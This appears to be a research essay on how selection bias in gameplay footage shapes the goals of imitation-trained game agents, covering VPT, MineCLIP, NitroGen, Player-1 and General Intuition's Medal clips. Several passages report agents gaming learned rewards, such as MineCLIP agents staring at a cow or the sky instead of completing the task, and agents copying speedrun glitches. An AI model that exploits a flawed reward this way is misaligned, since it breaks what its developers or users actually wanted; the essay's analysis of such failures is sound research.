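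The clone learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. But it rarely made a crafting table, the workbench that players need for most tools. In an hour of play, the paid players made 5.44 tables on average and the clone made 0.19. If the paid average includes sessions with a new world every half hour, those sessions will have raised it, since players need a new table in each new world.

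Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned the clone, which means training it further on a narrower dataset. They tried two datasets. One was the first five minutes of web videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "episode 1", and the other was the recordings of paid players building houses.

| | Early play from the web | Paid house-building |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of footage | about 3,000 | about 420 |
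| Increase in crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| Increase in wooden planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Increase in logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| New behaviour | none | wooden and stone tools |

The paid footage clearly helped much more, but the exact ratio of 213 is unreliable. Multiplying 213 by 0.19 gives about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times as many as the paid players made. Either the fine-tuned clone made far more tables than it needed, or the two figures have different baselines. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the original clone made a table in only 1.7% of hour-long episodes. That would fit a baseline well below 0.19, unless the clone made about eleven tables in each episode where it made any.

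### Why the web-trained clone fell short

One likely reason is the stage of the game. Each test began in a new world, where the player had no items, but the researchers had identified only about 3,000 of the 70,000 hours of video as opening minutes. A player in a later episode usually has a crafting table already. This cannot explain the difference between the two fine-tuned models, because both trained on early play.

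The paid footage also came with the real keypresses, while the web footage was labelled with the inverse dynamics model's guesses. This difference seems to matter less. When the researchers varied how much paid play they used to train the inverse dynamics model, the resulting clones stopped getting better at crafting beyond about 100 hours of paid play. The labels may still have been worse on web videos that looked unlike the paid recordings.

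There is better evidence for visual differences. The paid players used nearly the same version of the game as the tests, with fixed graphics settings, while people online choose their own. As the clone trained on web videos, it kept getting better at predicting unseen web play, but its loss on paid play, a measure of how badly it predicted those players' actions, began to rise after seven passes through the data. Of three clones of different sizes, the smallest was the worst at predicting web play and the best at predicting paid play. After a few steps of fine-tuning on the house-building footage, all three did better on other paid recordings, and the largest became the best. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* suggests that the larger clones had become too specialized to the look of web videos and could adjust quickly, but calls the evidence inconclusive. The quick improvement could also have come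 from a change in how the clones played, if they could already play as the paid players did.

The clone did not play worse as its loss rose. The researchers saw no notable fall in what it gathered and crafted, and versions with more web training did better after fine-tuning on house-building.

Compounding errors probably contributed too. A clone that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation absent from its data, where it is more likely to make another. A proficient player needs about 970 consecutive actions to make a crafting table. If each action had a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable slip, the clone would finish less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 0.1%, it would finish 38% of the time. Real slips are often recoverable, but a modest gain in accuracy could still multiply the number of tables.

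The remaining explanation is that the players had different aims. The house-builders had a task and a deadline, while someone recording a first episode may prefer to explore or chat. Crafting tables are a poor test of this explanation because players need one early on whether they want diamonds or a cottage. A clone that hardly ever makes one has probably failed at a step both goals require. In most of these cases, the shortfall looks more like a lack of skill than a wrong goal.

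A smaller experiment gives better evidence about aims. The researchers fine-tuned a clone on captioned videos so they could prompt it with sentences as it played. "I'm going to explore" made it travel farther, and "I'm going to collect seeds" made it collect more seeds. The clone had evidently learned several aims, and words could shift it between them. But "I'm going to make a house" had no convincing effect. When the researchers asked for a wooden pickaxe and the clone had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. They attribute this to what players usually craft next. Here the frequency of an action in the footage did override an instruction, although most players would also want to upgrade to stone.

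Paid play did not always beat web play. Clones that Baker and colleagues trained from scratch on up to 1,000 hours of paid play made no crafting tables, and clones made them only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of web footage. Three years later, Hafner and colleagues trained a clone on paid play alone, and it made a table in 63.8% of episodes, compared with 4.7% for the VPT clone that Baker and colleagues had fine-tuned on web footage of the early game. The newer clone was a different model that took sharper images as input, and it trained only on sequences in which the player achieved something on a list of tasks. Neither project trained the same model on equal amounts of web and paid play from the same stage of the game with matching graphics, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from who uploads what.

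### Giving the clone a goal

OpenAI next gave the clone an explicit goal, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. The researchers wrote a reward function by hand and trained the clone on it by reinforcement learning. The agent received 1/8 for each of its first eight logs, 1 for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for every diamond pickaxe, with other rewards along the way. The researchers kept the rewards for bulk materials small so that the agent would not keep collecting planks and neglect the crafting table.

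An agent that started from scratch earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the general clone learned to mine iron ore and craft furnaces, but never learned to smelt iron. The best agent, which started from the clone fine-tuned on web videos of early-game play, made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People OpenAI paid to pursue the same goal made an iron pickaxe 57% of the time and a diamond pickaxe 12% of the time.

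The training also included a penalty for departing from the video-trained policy. The penalty was

ρ × KL(π_video, π_agent)

The weight ρ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% each round, reaching about 0.03 after the roughly 4,000 rounds of training. Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably forgot later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn it a reward.

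This is good evidence that developers can redirect a clone when they can write down what they want. The videos supplied skills that the agent could not have found by trial and error, and the reward determined what it used them for. But the videos still had some influence over its aims. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* explains that when several actions seem equally valuable, the penalty should make the agent act as the video-trained policy would. This helps the agent explore, but it would also preserve an unwanted habit that did not affect the reward.

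Selection in the videos can also limit which goals a reward can teach. The researchers think the agent that started from the general clone failed to smelt iron because the clone was so unlikely to try it, and a reward cannot reinforce something an agent never does. In a preliminary test, an agent that started from the house-building clone learned faster at first, but one that started from early web play overtook it after 800,000 episodes. The web footage was better preparation for a long task, even though training on it had produced far fewer crafting tables.

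### Learning a reward from narration

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted a reward for tasks that had no hand-written one. They collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, 33 years of footage, by finding channels that posted about Minecraft and taking their uploads. They required an English transcript and at least 100 views, a minimum that would exclude more than half of all YouTube videos. From these videos they took 640,000 clips, each up to 16 seconds long, in which the narrator named one of the game's creatures, blocks or items.

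They used these clips to train a reward model called MineCLIP. It computes a similarity score s(v, t) for a video clip v and a piece of text t. Training raises the score of each clip's own narration relative to narration from other clips, by increasing

exp(s(v, t)) / Σ exp(s(v, t′))

where the sum runs over the clip's own text and the others. A matching term does the same for choosing the right clip for a text.

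MineCLIP rewards an agent by comparing how well the instruction and some alternative descriptions match the agent's last 16 frames. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The model gives a probability P that the instruction is the best match. With N descriptions in total, the reward is max(P − 1/N, 0), so it is zero unless P is higher than chance. With four descriptions and a P of 0.7, the reward is 0.45.

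Fan and colleagues compared the MineCLIP reward with rewards they wrote by hand for eight tasks and found no statistically significant difference overall, though results varied a lot by task. Agents with MineCLIP hunted cows successfully 83.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for agents with the hand-written reward, but sheared sheep only 12.1% of the time, compared with 52.3%. On these tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received a reward for succeeding. On four others, such as finding an ocean, MineCLIP was their only reward.

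### What narrators leave out

MineCLIP's score reflects what a narrator would probably be talking about, which may not be what the player has achieved. With enough data, the score approaches

log [p(t | v) / p(t)]

apart from a term that is the same for every text. Here p(t | v) is the probability that a narrator says t during footage like v, and p(t) is the probability of hearing it over any footage.

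People tend not to mention what is obvious, as the web-text counts of murders and hugs showed. Suppose players say they need milk when they spot a cow, but are talking about something else by the time they milk it. The words "milk a cow" would then match footage of a distant cow better than footage of the milking. An agent that maximised this reward would find a cow and stand there without milking it. Selective narration adds a separate log term to the score, just as selective uploading added log w to the inferred reward.

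Some reporting bias doesn't distort the reward. If narrators rarely mention milking at any point, dividing by p(t) corrects for that. If exciting footage makes them talk more about everything, the effect cancels when MineCLIP compares several descriptions of the same frames. The reward is distorted when people talk about a particular activity at times when they aren't doing it.

Agents behaved roughly as this account predicts. Fan and colleagues found that the simple reward could make an agent stare at an object without approaching it. For tasks involving stationary objects, they switched to rewarding increases in P, so that continuing to stare earned nothing. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the named creature was in view. An agent they told to hunt a chicken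 kept looking at the sky and never caught one.

Jiang and colleagues blame clips in which the words and pictures don't match. They made new transcripts, kept the half of the clips that matched best, and retrained MineCLIP without changing its design. The success rate for hunting chickens rose from 0% to 15.3%, and for hunting pigs from 1.5% to 14.1%, though results varied widely between runs. They then changed the training so that the score tended to rise as the target filled more of the screen, which raised the success rates to 26.1% for chickens and 30.6% for pigs. The learning algorithm and its settings stayed the same throughout, so the original failure was at least partly a goal error in the reward model. The second improvement came from the researchers' assumption that getting closer to the target is progress, which the narrators had not supplied.

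Jiang and colleagues also got a success rate of only 11.6% at hunting cows with the original MineCLIP, far below the 83.5% in *MineDojo*, so the result depends heavily on the rest of the training. Either poor alignment between speech and video or choosing clips by the objects that people name could produce the staring by itself. Selective narration is another plausible cause, but neither team measured what narrators leave out, and nobody has isolated its effect.

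Open-ended goals are harder still. Fan and colleagues tested whether MineCLIP agreed with people about which clips showed a given task. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, it scored at least 97 on the four simple tasks, such as digging a hole, but 63.7 on "build a house". Success checks are hardest to write by hand for goals like building a house, so developers would have to rely more on the learned reward.

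### Later agents

*Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) combined the two approaches by fine-tuning VPT policies with MineCLIP's score as an extra reward. The agent received this reward only when the score reached a new high for the episode, so staring at a cow would soon stop earning it more. It also received a reward of 1 for obtaining the right item.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an agent called Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds without online video or any other human data. It crafted items through a simpler interface than VPT's mouse and keyboard, and it could practise in the game for as long as it needed. Robots often can't practise so freely, because a half-trained robot may break things.

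Hafner and colleagues built its successor, Dreamer 4, to learn without playing the game itself. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had paid people to make. It first learned a world model, then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. It then practised those tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model. In tests, where the researchers gave it the tasks in order, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. They say it used 100 times less data than VPT, but that counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI found. OpenAI kept only 70,000 of those hours, which is about 28 times what Dreamer 4 used.

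Dreamer 4 also uses data selected for success to learn behaviour, but not to learn how the world works. Half of its training data consists of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks, and the cloning uses only these. The world model learns only from the other half, which the researchers sampled without regard to success, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained only on successes could overestimate the chance of success, like someone who judged the risky jump from posted clips, and the agent would then practise in a simulation where actions succeed too often.

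When Hafner and colleagues gave the world model keypresses for only 100 of its roughly 2,500 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with keypresses for all of them. They propose pretraining on general internet video next. If they do, uploaders' choices would shape what the world model predicts, and resampling could not restore failures that were never uploaded.

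## NitroGen: game videos from a practice that began with speedrunners

OpenAI had to work out which keys its Minecraft players had pressed. Some players save developers that trouble by using an input overlay, software that shows a small gamepad in a corner of the video and lights up each button as the player presses it. In December 2025, researchers at Nvidia and several universities released NitroGen, an agent that learned from such videos by behavioural cloning.

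Input overlays show a player's controller inputs on screen. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues explain in *NitroGen* (2026) that speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, were at first the main users of these overlays, but that both expert and casual players now use them in many action games. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of footage with overlays, in 38,739 videos with an average length of 1 hour 50 minutes. To find the controller on screen, they compared frames with about 300 pictures of common gamepads. A trained model then read the buttons and sticks, with 96% accuracy for the buttons on test recordings. The researchers also masked the overlay in NitroGen's training footage so that the agent could not copy the inputs from it.

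The footage covers more than 1,000 games but comes from only 818 creators, who contributed an average of about 87 hours each. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the 40,000 hours left after filtering. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of those hours and platformers for 18.4%.

### Speedruns and glitches

Speedrunners of a popular game usually compete in several categories with different rules. In "any%", players only have to reach the ending. In "100%", they also have to complete or collect everything. "Glitchless" categories ban glitches, which are bugs that players can exploit. Many skips, or routes that leave out part of the game, depend on glitches. In *Super Mario 64*, players are supposed to collect 70 stars before the final battle, but speedrunners discovered that repeated backwards jumps on a staircase build up enough speed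 to carry Mario past the barriers that should stop him. They can finish the game without any stars in under ten minutes, whereas collecting all 120 takes the best players around an hour and a half.

An agent should copy the backwards jumps if its user wants the fastest possible ending, but not if its user wants the stars. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green et al., 2025) suggests several uses for game-playing agents, including testing games and joining people in cooperative ones. An agent that slips through a wall while testing has found a bug that the studio wants to know about, but a companion that does so leaves the person it is playing with behind at the start of the level. The companion's mistake is a goal error, because it correctly predicted what the glitch would do and carried it out skilfully.

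Nobody has published what share of NitroGen's footage is speedruns. Magne and colleagues say they chose videos to balance casual and competitive play, but they don't report how much they have of either. The average video length doesn't help, since both a long speedrun and an ordinary livestream can last two hours. Sports and battle royale games account for 9.8% of the filtered hours, and people seldom speedrun matches against other players, so the share is probably below about 90%, but it could be anywhere in that range. The researchers have released the dataset, so someone could count the speedruns.

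Even a few speedrunners could have a large influence, because they play the same levels over and over. Suppose a hundred casual players each upload one trip through a level, all using the door. One speedrunner uploads 300 attempts and uses a glitch to go through the wall every time. Only 1% of the players use the glitch, but it appears in 75% of the recorded trips.

The agent might learn to tell the two groups apart by the timer that speedrunners usually display. Magne and colleagues mention progress trackers among the clutter in their footage. The agent could learn to use glitches when a timer is visible and to play normally when it isn't. Ordinary games don't show this timer, so the agent might play them like a casual player. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by adding a timer to the picture.

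NitroGen may also be bad at copying glitches, because many of them need exact timing and the overlays lag slightly behind the player's real inputs. If the model that reads the buttons were right on 96% of frames and its errors were independent, it would label a twenty-frame trick without a mistake only 44% of the time. An agent that tries a glitch and fails has learned the wrong goal and also lacks the skill to achieve it.

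### Removing the quiet stretches

When Magne and colleagues trained on all 71,000 hours, the model predicted "do nothing" too often. VPT's clones had the same problem, and OpenAI removed the idle frames. The NitroGen team instead removed whole segments, keeping only those in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick in at least half of the timesteps. This left 55% of the data.

The discarded footage probably included loading screens, cutscenes and streamers chatting to their viewers, but players also stop pressing buttons when they read a quest description, study a map or plan a route. The filter can also favour reckless play. For example, one player might wait behind a crate for eight seconds until a guard turns away, then cross the yard in four, while another runs straight across and spends eight seconds fighting the guard. If a segment covers those twelve seconds, the filter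 discards the careful player's entire crossing and keeps the reckless player's.

This selection depends on what the player did, so it isn't harmless, as it would be if it depended only on the starting situation. For a segment that is mostly waiting, w is zero and log w is minus infinity. A learner that treated the filtered footage as a fair sample and inferred a reward from it would conclude that long waits are never worthwhile.

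A dataset of full play sessions gives a rough idea of how much real play NitroGen's filter removed. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 experienced players and recorded 5,000 hours. They filtered out footage such as long cutscenes and moments when the player switched to another window, and kept 86.8%. If NitroGen's videos had a similar share of unusable footage, most of what its filter discarded was real play. The comparison is loose, because the recruits played different games with a keyboard and mouse, and streamers probably spend more time talking.

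The filter did address a real problem, since without it NitroGen might have stood still far more than any human player. Magne and colleagues don't compare how often the finished agent and real players wait in the same situations, which would show whether the filter overcorrected.

Developers can also keep the pauses and give them less weight. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Player-1*, a project from October that trained agents on recorded play and then on practice games. They sort recorded moments into nine overlapping groups by the controls in use, and put everything else, including waiting, in a tenth. The first nine groups each have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.1, so waiting supplies at most 1.1% of the training examples. They wanted the agent to see more of certain rare actions, such as left mouse clicks, which made up less than 1% of the inputs in the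 original recordings but were often critical to progress.

### Does NitroGen want to fight?

To find out whether the videos helped with an unfamiliar game, Magne and colleagues left one 3D action role-playing game out of the training data. They then trained two copies of the same network on 30 hours of that game. One started from NitroGen and the other from scratch. The conference version of *NitroGen* gives their average completion rates:

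| Kind of task | From scratch | From NitroGen | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 48.3% | 73.3% | 52% |
| Navigation | 48.0% | 60.0% | 25% |
| Specific to the game | 63.3% | 66.6% | 5% |

Fighting and moving around are similar in many games, so footage of other games is good practice for them, but that footage doesn't include mechanics that exist in only one game. This is a simpler explanation than NitroGen having learned to favor fighting from busy footage of action games. Genre also seems to matter. Starting from NitroGen helped less in a roguelike viewed from above at an angle, where the average relative gain was 10%. Magne and colleagues think this is because their dataset has less footage of games that look and play like this one.

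NitroGen was not consistently best at combat before the extra training either. In 3D games it completed 61.2% of combat tasks and 56.3% of game-specific ones. In top-down 2D games, the figures were 46.0% and 61.5%, and in side-scrolling games 44.8% and 54.0%. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so these figures are weak evidence about the agent's strengths.

Completion rates are even weaker evidence about NitroGen's goals, because they measure what an agent can do when the situation prompts it. Magne and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the opening image was enough to prompt the right behaviour. An agent that starts in front of a boss will fight whether it seeks out fights or just does what players usually do there. The CoinRun agents' training levels had the same ambiguity, which the researchers resolved only by moving the coin. A comparable test for NitroGen would place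 an enemy beside an open path to the exit, or use a gate that opens only when the player stands still.

NitroGen's design also makes it hard for the agent to pursue a goal for long. It takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 actions, and the researchers found no benefit from adding earlier frames. It has no memory of how long it has been playing, so it cannot be trying to save time over a whole level, although it can reproduce the hurried movements of players who were trying to.

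It also receives no instructions, and a player's purpose is often unclear from a picture. Wang and colleagues gave four general-purpose models multiple-choice questions about recorded play. The models identified the player's current action 44.5% of the time with frames alone and 58.6% with a short written instruction as well. Part of that gain is unsurprising, since the instruction described what the player was doing. The models were less accurate at predicting what the player would do next. The short instruction barely helped, raising the score from 34.6% to 34.8%, but adding the player's longer-term goals raised it to 41.8%.

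NitroGen did badly in some later comparisons. It scored 22.0% on Wang and colleagues' main test of choosing actions, where guessing would score 25%. Two other game-playing agents also scored close to chance on that test. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, NitroGen failed every attempt at 200 Minecraft combat tasks. Both teams had to convert its gamepad actions into keyboard and mouse controls. These results suggest that it lacks skill with unfamiliar games and controls, but they don't show what it would pursue if it could play those games.

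Magne and colleagues warn that their dataset is biased towards action games and gamepad games, so the agent may do worse at strategy and simulation games. They don't discuss how people who display their inputs might play differently from people who don't.

### When the route becomes the goal

An older project shows more directly how one person's playthrough can become an agent's goal. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, trained agents on three Atari games in which points are so rare that ordinary trial and error gets almost nowhere. For each game, they first trained a network on three YouTube videos so that it would recognise the same moment of play despite differences in colour, size and picture quality. They then took one video and placed a checkpoint at every sixteenth frame. The agent's reward was

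r = 0.5 if similarity(agent's screen, checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The agent had to collect the checkpoints roughly in order. At any moment, only the next two could earn it a reward.

| Game | Average human score | Agent with route reward only | Agent with route reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| *Pitfall!* | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
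| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

The agents scored far higher than an average person, even though they did not see the game's score. Following the route in the videos worked as a substitute for pursuing the score because the people in the videos were good at scoring. The researchers list 13 videos, each with a score above the human average for its game. The highest, for *Montezuma's Revenge*, is 242,900, about 51 times the average. Selection for impressive play was useful here because a typical player's video would have shown a much worse route.

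Following the expert's route was still a different goal from scoring points. Adding the game's points to the reward raised the results by 56% in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 40% in *Pitfall!*. Aytar and colleagues also observed that, with practice, their agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* learned to time its jumps over an enemy better but still followed the expert's path.

The route reward counts only the next two checkpoints. If the agent finds a shortcut to a treasure that the player in the video reached a hundred checkpoints later, it earns nothing there and has to go back to earn more. If the player glitched through a wall, the next checkpoint is on the far side, and an agent that walks round by the normal path earns nothing on the way. The glitch is then the fastest way to the next reward, whether or not anyone wanted the agent to use it. An engineer could at least discover this by reading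 the list of checkpoints, but NitroGen has no such list.

### Setting the goal afterwards

One reply is that footage only needs to teach an agent to play, and developers can set the goal later. Magne and colleagues take this view of NitroGen. They describe it as a model that reacts quickly but cannot plan far ahead, and as a foundation for later training with language and reinforcement learning.

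Yue and colleagues had a similar ambition for Pixels2Play, the agent in *Pixels to Play*. They trained it on recordings by paid players and on public videos, and wanted it to obey requests such as "play defensively". The 2025 version could play simple games at about the level of a novice, but they were still planning to make it follow text. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained its successor on more than 8,300 hours of human play. Wang and colleagues note that this dataset has only one written instruction every few minutes.

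Instructions can help an agent choose only among behaviours it has already learned. Playing defensively often means holding a position and waiting, and NitroGen's filter tends to remove that kind of play. If few examples remain in the footage, the agent may not know how to play defensively when instructed to.

*Player-1* provides better evidence for the reply. Ouyang and colleagues began with just 16.4 hours of recorded play from 172 games. They then used reinforcement learning in sixteen simple games they had built, with programmed rewards such as a point for each flag reached or enemy defeated. On a set of 100 Minecraft tasks, the smaller of their two agents succeeded 17.67% of the time after learning from recordings alone, 16.67% after reinforcement learning alone, and 51.67% after both. The recordings seem to have taught the agent basic control of the game, which reinforcement learning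 could then build on, much as VPT's clone did for OpenAI's diamond pickaxe agent.

The choice of rewards introduces a bias of its own. Seven of the sixteen practice games involve aiming or combat. On the full set of 300 Minecraft tasks, reinforcement learning raised the smaller agent's success rate from 12.5% to 52.3% in combat, but only from 6.6% to 10.4% in gathering materials. In the practice games, the share of turns in which the agent used two or more controls at once also rose from 64.7% to 93.2%, although it was not rewarded for doing so. Frantic play can therefore come from the reward as well as from the footage. Yue and colleagues make a related complaint that many game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning aim solely to speedrun the game.

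The recordings in *Player-1* came without suitable instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues used a language model to infer them. They gave it up to twelve frames and the list of the player's actions, and it generated a goal that would fit the clip. For one clip from the shooting game *Valorant*, the generated instruction was to block a lane and fall back behind cover, so the dataset does include some defensive play. But an inferred goal can hide an unusual method. If a speedrunner slips through a wall to the exit, "reach the exit" fits the clip, and an agent trained on it would learn that going through walls is a normal way to follow that instruction.

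Reinforcement learning would not necessarily correct the habit. If the reward is one point per flag, the agent gets the same point for a flag it reached through a wall. Ouyang and colleagues limit each practice episode to 50 turns, so if one of their games had such a glitch, an agent that used it could collect more flags per episode.

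## Medal: training on clips that players chose to save

NitroGen learned from videos that ran for almost two hours on average, so they included plenty of ordinary play. Medal is an app for saving highlights. It records a game continuously in the background, and when something happens that the player wants to keep, they press a button to save roughly the last thirty seconds. General Intuition, a laboratory that launched in October 2025, trains agents on these clips. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, also founded Medal. Most reports call the laboratory a Medal spin-out, but GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* describes the two as sister companies with the same parent.

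The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* reports roughly two billion Medal clips a year from more than 10 million monthly users. Medal's own figures are higher, at 2.5 billion clips and 15 million users, or about 167 clips per user per year. If each clip lasts thirty seconds, the average user saves about 83 minutes of play a year, less than half of one three-hour session. General Intuition can train only on clips that players then upload, and players can opt out.

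Accounts differ on whether Medal records button presses. The technology site i-SCOOP says it records exactly which button a player pressed and when. Medal says its app translates each press into a game action, such as "jump", then discards the original. In the Latent Space podcast interview *World Models & General Intuition* (2025), De Witte says that thousands of people labelled the possible actions in each game. During training, General Intuition can convert an action back into the usual key for that game, but it can't recover which key a particular player pressed. It can therefore clone players without guessing their actions from the video, which OpenAI had to do for Minecraft.

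### The case for highlights

When the laboratory launched, De Witte told TechCrunch that players tend to post very good and very bad moments. He called this a "selection bias" towards the data a developer wants.

De Witte's argument is strongest for rare events. In the Latent Space interview, he and his hosts compare Medal's save button with the way Tesla drivers report a fault just after it happens. Tesla has little use for ten hours of driving through a desert, but a near miss is valuable. De Witte says that many companies spend the last 20% of their effort on the kind of adversity that players save unprompted. He hopes game clips will let the next self-driving company manage with 1%, or perhaps 10%, of the driving data, though he doesn't claim that clips alone can produce a self-driving car.

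Highlights can also be better examples to copy. De Witte says his agent sometimes does superhuman things because it learns them from exceptional moments, and that peak human performance is the dataset's baseline. The Atari agents that followed expert videos also benefited from impressive play.

Medal's clips have two further advantages over most online video. The recorder is always on, so players have less reason to perform for it than a vlogger filming a morning routine does. The clips also come from millions of people, so no single speedrunner is likely to dominate them, whereas NitroGen's footage came from 818 creators.

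### What saving after the event does

A player who saves a clip already knows how it ended. Let E mean that something worth saving happens within the next thirty seconds. If players save every such moment and nothing else, a clone trained on the clips learns

π_clip(a | o) = π(a | o) × P(E | o, a) / P(E | o)

where π is how people really play. The fraction is above 1 for any action that makes a notable event more likely than usual in that situation, so the clone takes that action more often than people do.

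Suppose 1,000 players are hiding behind a wall in a shooting game. Most of them wait, and a few step out.

| What the player did | Players | Brilliant kill | Absurd death | Nothing notable | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepped out | 100 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Waited | 900 | 9 | 9 | 882 | 18 |

Only 10% of the players stepped out, but a clone trained on the clips steps out 53% of the time. An agent that inferred a reward from the clips would make the same mistake, because the log w term adds about 2.3 to the reward for stepping out.

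In the staircase example, players posted mostly successes, which made the jump look easier than it was. Here they save triumphs and disasters equally, as de Witte describes, so the clips show the true ratio of one to the other. The clone still takes far too many risks. It also copies the moves that led to deaths as readily as the moves that led to kills, unless the developer labels them. Medal records events such as goals, so General Intuition may be able to label many clips as good or bad, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

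A world model trained on the same clips could learn the wrong risks. In actual play, a player who steps out is ten times as likely to die as one who waits (10% compared with 1%). In the clips, half of the players in each group die. A planner using that model would therefore have no reason to stay behind the wall, even though its only goal, survival, was correct.

The distortion is small for actions that have little effect on whether anything notable happens. Players probably climb ladders and steer round crates in much the same way before a highlight as at any other time. Clips should therefore be good for teaching movement but poor for teaching how often to take risks.

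The clips also contain more ordinary behaviour than the word "highlight" suggests. The agent that de Witte demonstrated to Latent Space opened the scoreboard for no particular reason, as players do, and hid while it reloaded. But a thirty-second clip cannot show a long wait. If someone guards a doorway for five minutes and then wins the round, the clip contains at most the last tenth of the wait, and it always ends with something happening. A host raised a similar objection, that much of life and play is boring. De Witte replied that it "makes you think" and then discussed how the length of an agent's memory shapes its behaviour.

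### Clips as places to practise

The clips may be most useful for choosing what an agent practises. Latent Space lists a plan to use them, including the negative events, to move from imitation to reinforcement learning inside world models. For example, an agent could start in a simulation of the moments before a crash and try different actions until it avoided it. A separate reward would supply the goal, and the players' choices would mainly determine which situations the agent faced.

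This is close to the harmless case in which selection depends only on the starting situation, except that players chose the clips for what happened next. If every doorway in the saved clips had an enemy behind it, a world model trained on them might always generate one there. The agent would then learn to expect an ambush at every door. Adding ordinary footage of empty doorways would correct that, and the clips could still supply the difficult cases.

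### MIRA

General Intuition's most detailed publication describes a model trained on bot play rather than saved clips. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model of Rocket League, a football game played with cars. General Intuition built the model with the French laboratory Kyutai and the game company Epic Games. The model generates the views of four players at 20 frames a second in response to their key presses. Its training data was 10,000 hours of matches in which a bot called Nexto drove every car. The description of the released dataset, Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, confirms that the dataset contains no human play.

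The researchers compared the bots with human players, using about 5,000 hours of public Medal clips. The bots took about 390 actions a minute, with little variation. The people mostly took fewer than 350, and ranged from nearly idle to frantic. This is further evidence that saved clips include slow play, though it doesn't show whether those players took more risks than usual.

MIRA is useful here because its data is skewed in a known way and the researchers measured some of the effects. To test whether the model followed commands, they trained a classifier to recognise nine controls from video, then compared its accuracy on MIRA's generated play and on reconstructions of real play. Accuracy was almost the same on both for common controls, but lower on generated play for rare ones, such as rolling in the air and reversing. Across the nine controls, the correlation between this relative accuracy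 and the logarithm of how often the bots used the control was 0.82.

The bots rarely let the ball lie still, and in MIRA an untouched ball tends to start rolling towards a goal. This is a belief error, and a world model trained on highlights might make the same kind of error about quiet moments. Stationary cars were just as unusual in the data, yet MIRA keeps them still when nobody presses a key, probably because the key presses indicate whether a car should move and the model has no such signal for the ball.

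The model also picked up a habit from the bots. They open almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and MIRA's car often does the same even when the human player doesn't command it. In about forty minutes of human play, the researchers counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. MIRA can also drive any car whose commands are missing, because the researchers hid some players' actions during training and the model learned to fill them in. A world model trained this way on Medal clips would probably drive those cars the way people play just before a moment they choose to save.

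GamesBeat asked de Witte whether Medal's data is skewed because players upload their victories and not their worst matches. He called this a shallow criticism and said the company has access to all sorts of data, including players' actions. Action labels show what players did in each clip, but they don't cover the play that nobody saved. He also argued that it is better to start with a very large dataset and improve it than to start with a small one. Hu and colleagues found some support for this, as their model kept getting better at following commands with more hours of distinct footage, even after its picture quality had stopped improving. But they attribute many of its remaining failures to imbalances in the data, and another 10,000 hours of footage from the same bots would not correct those imbalances because it would contain the same kickoffs.

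### What the demonstrations leave open

According to i-SCOOP, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting from June 2026, General Intuition also used the model that plays a game like Fortnite to steer a large four-legged robot around an office. The team had adapted the model with eight minutes of real-world data collected on the street. The robot sometimes clipped a chair leg or a bin.

Eight minutes is very little, so the model had probably already learned a good deal about moving through space. The company has not published how many trials it ran, how often they succeeded, or how well a model trained without the clips would have done. The demonstration is also poor evidence about goals, because the team had set the robot to explore by default.

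The agent in the Latent Space interview is more relevant because it had learned purely by imitation, without reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, and could not yet follow written instructions. Any aims it had must therefore have come from the recordings. But nobody has published a measurement of the goals that General Intuition's agents learned from Medal clips, and the company has not described how it filters or weights the clips. This does not seem to trouble investors. In August, IO+'s *AI company general intuition is on track to reach $6 billion* (2026) reported that the company was working on a further investment of about $200 million.

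It would not be hard to test which goal an agent has learned. In some shooting games, the defending team wins if time runs out, so a defending agent that wants to win should hold its position, while one that wants highlights should go looking for a fight. The testers would have to make it obvious that waiting was safe, because even an agent that wants to win might leave its position if it had learned from clips that trouble always arrives.

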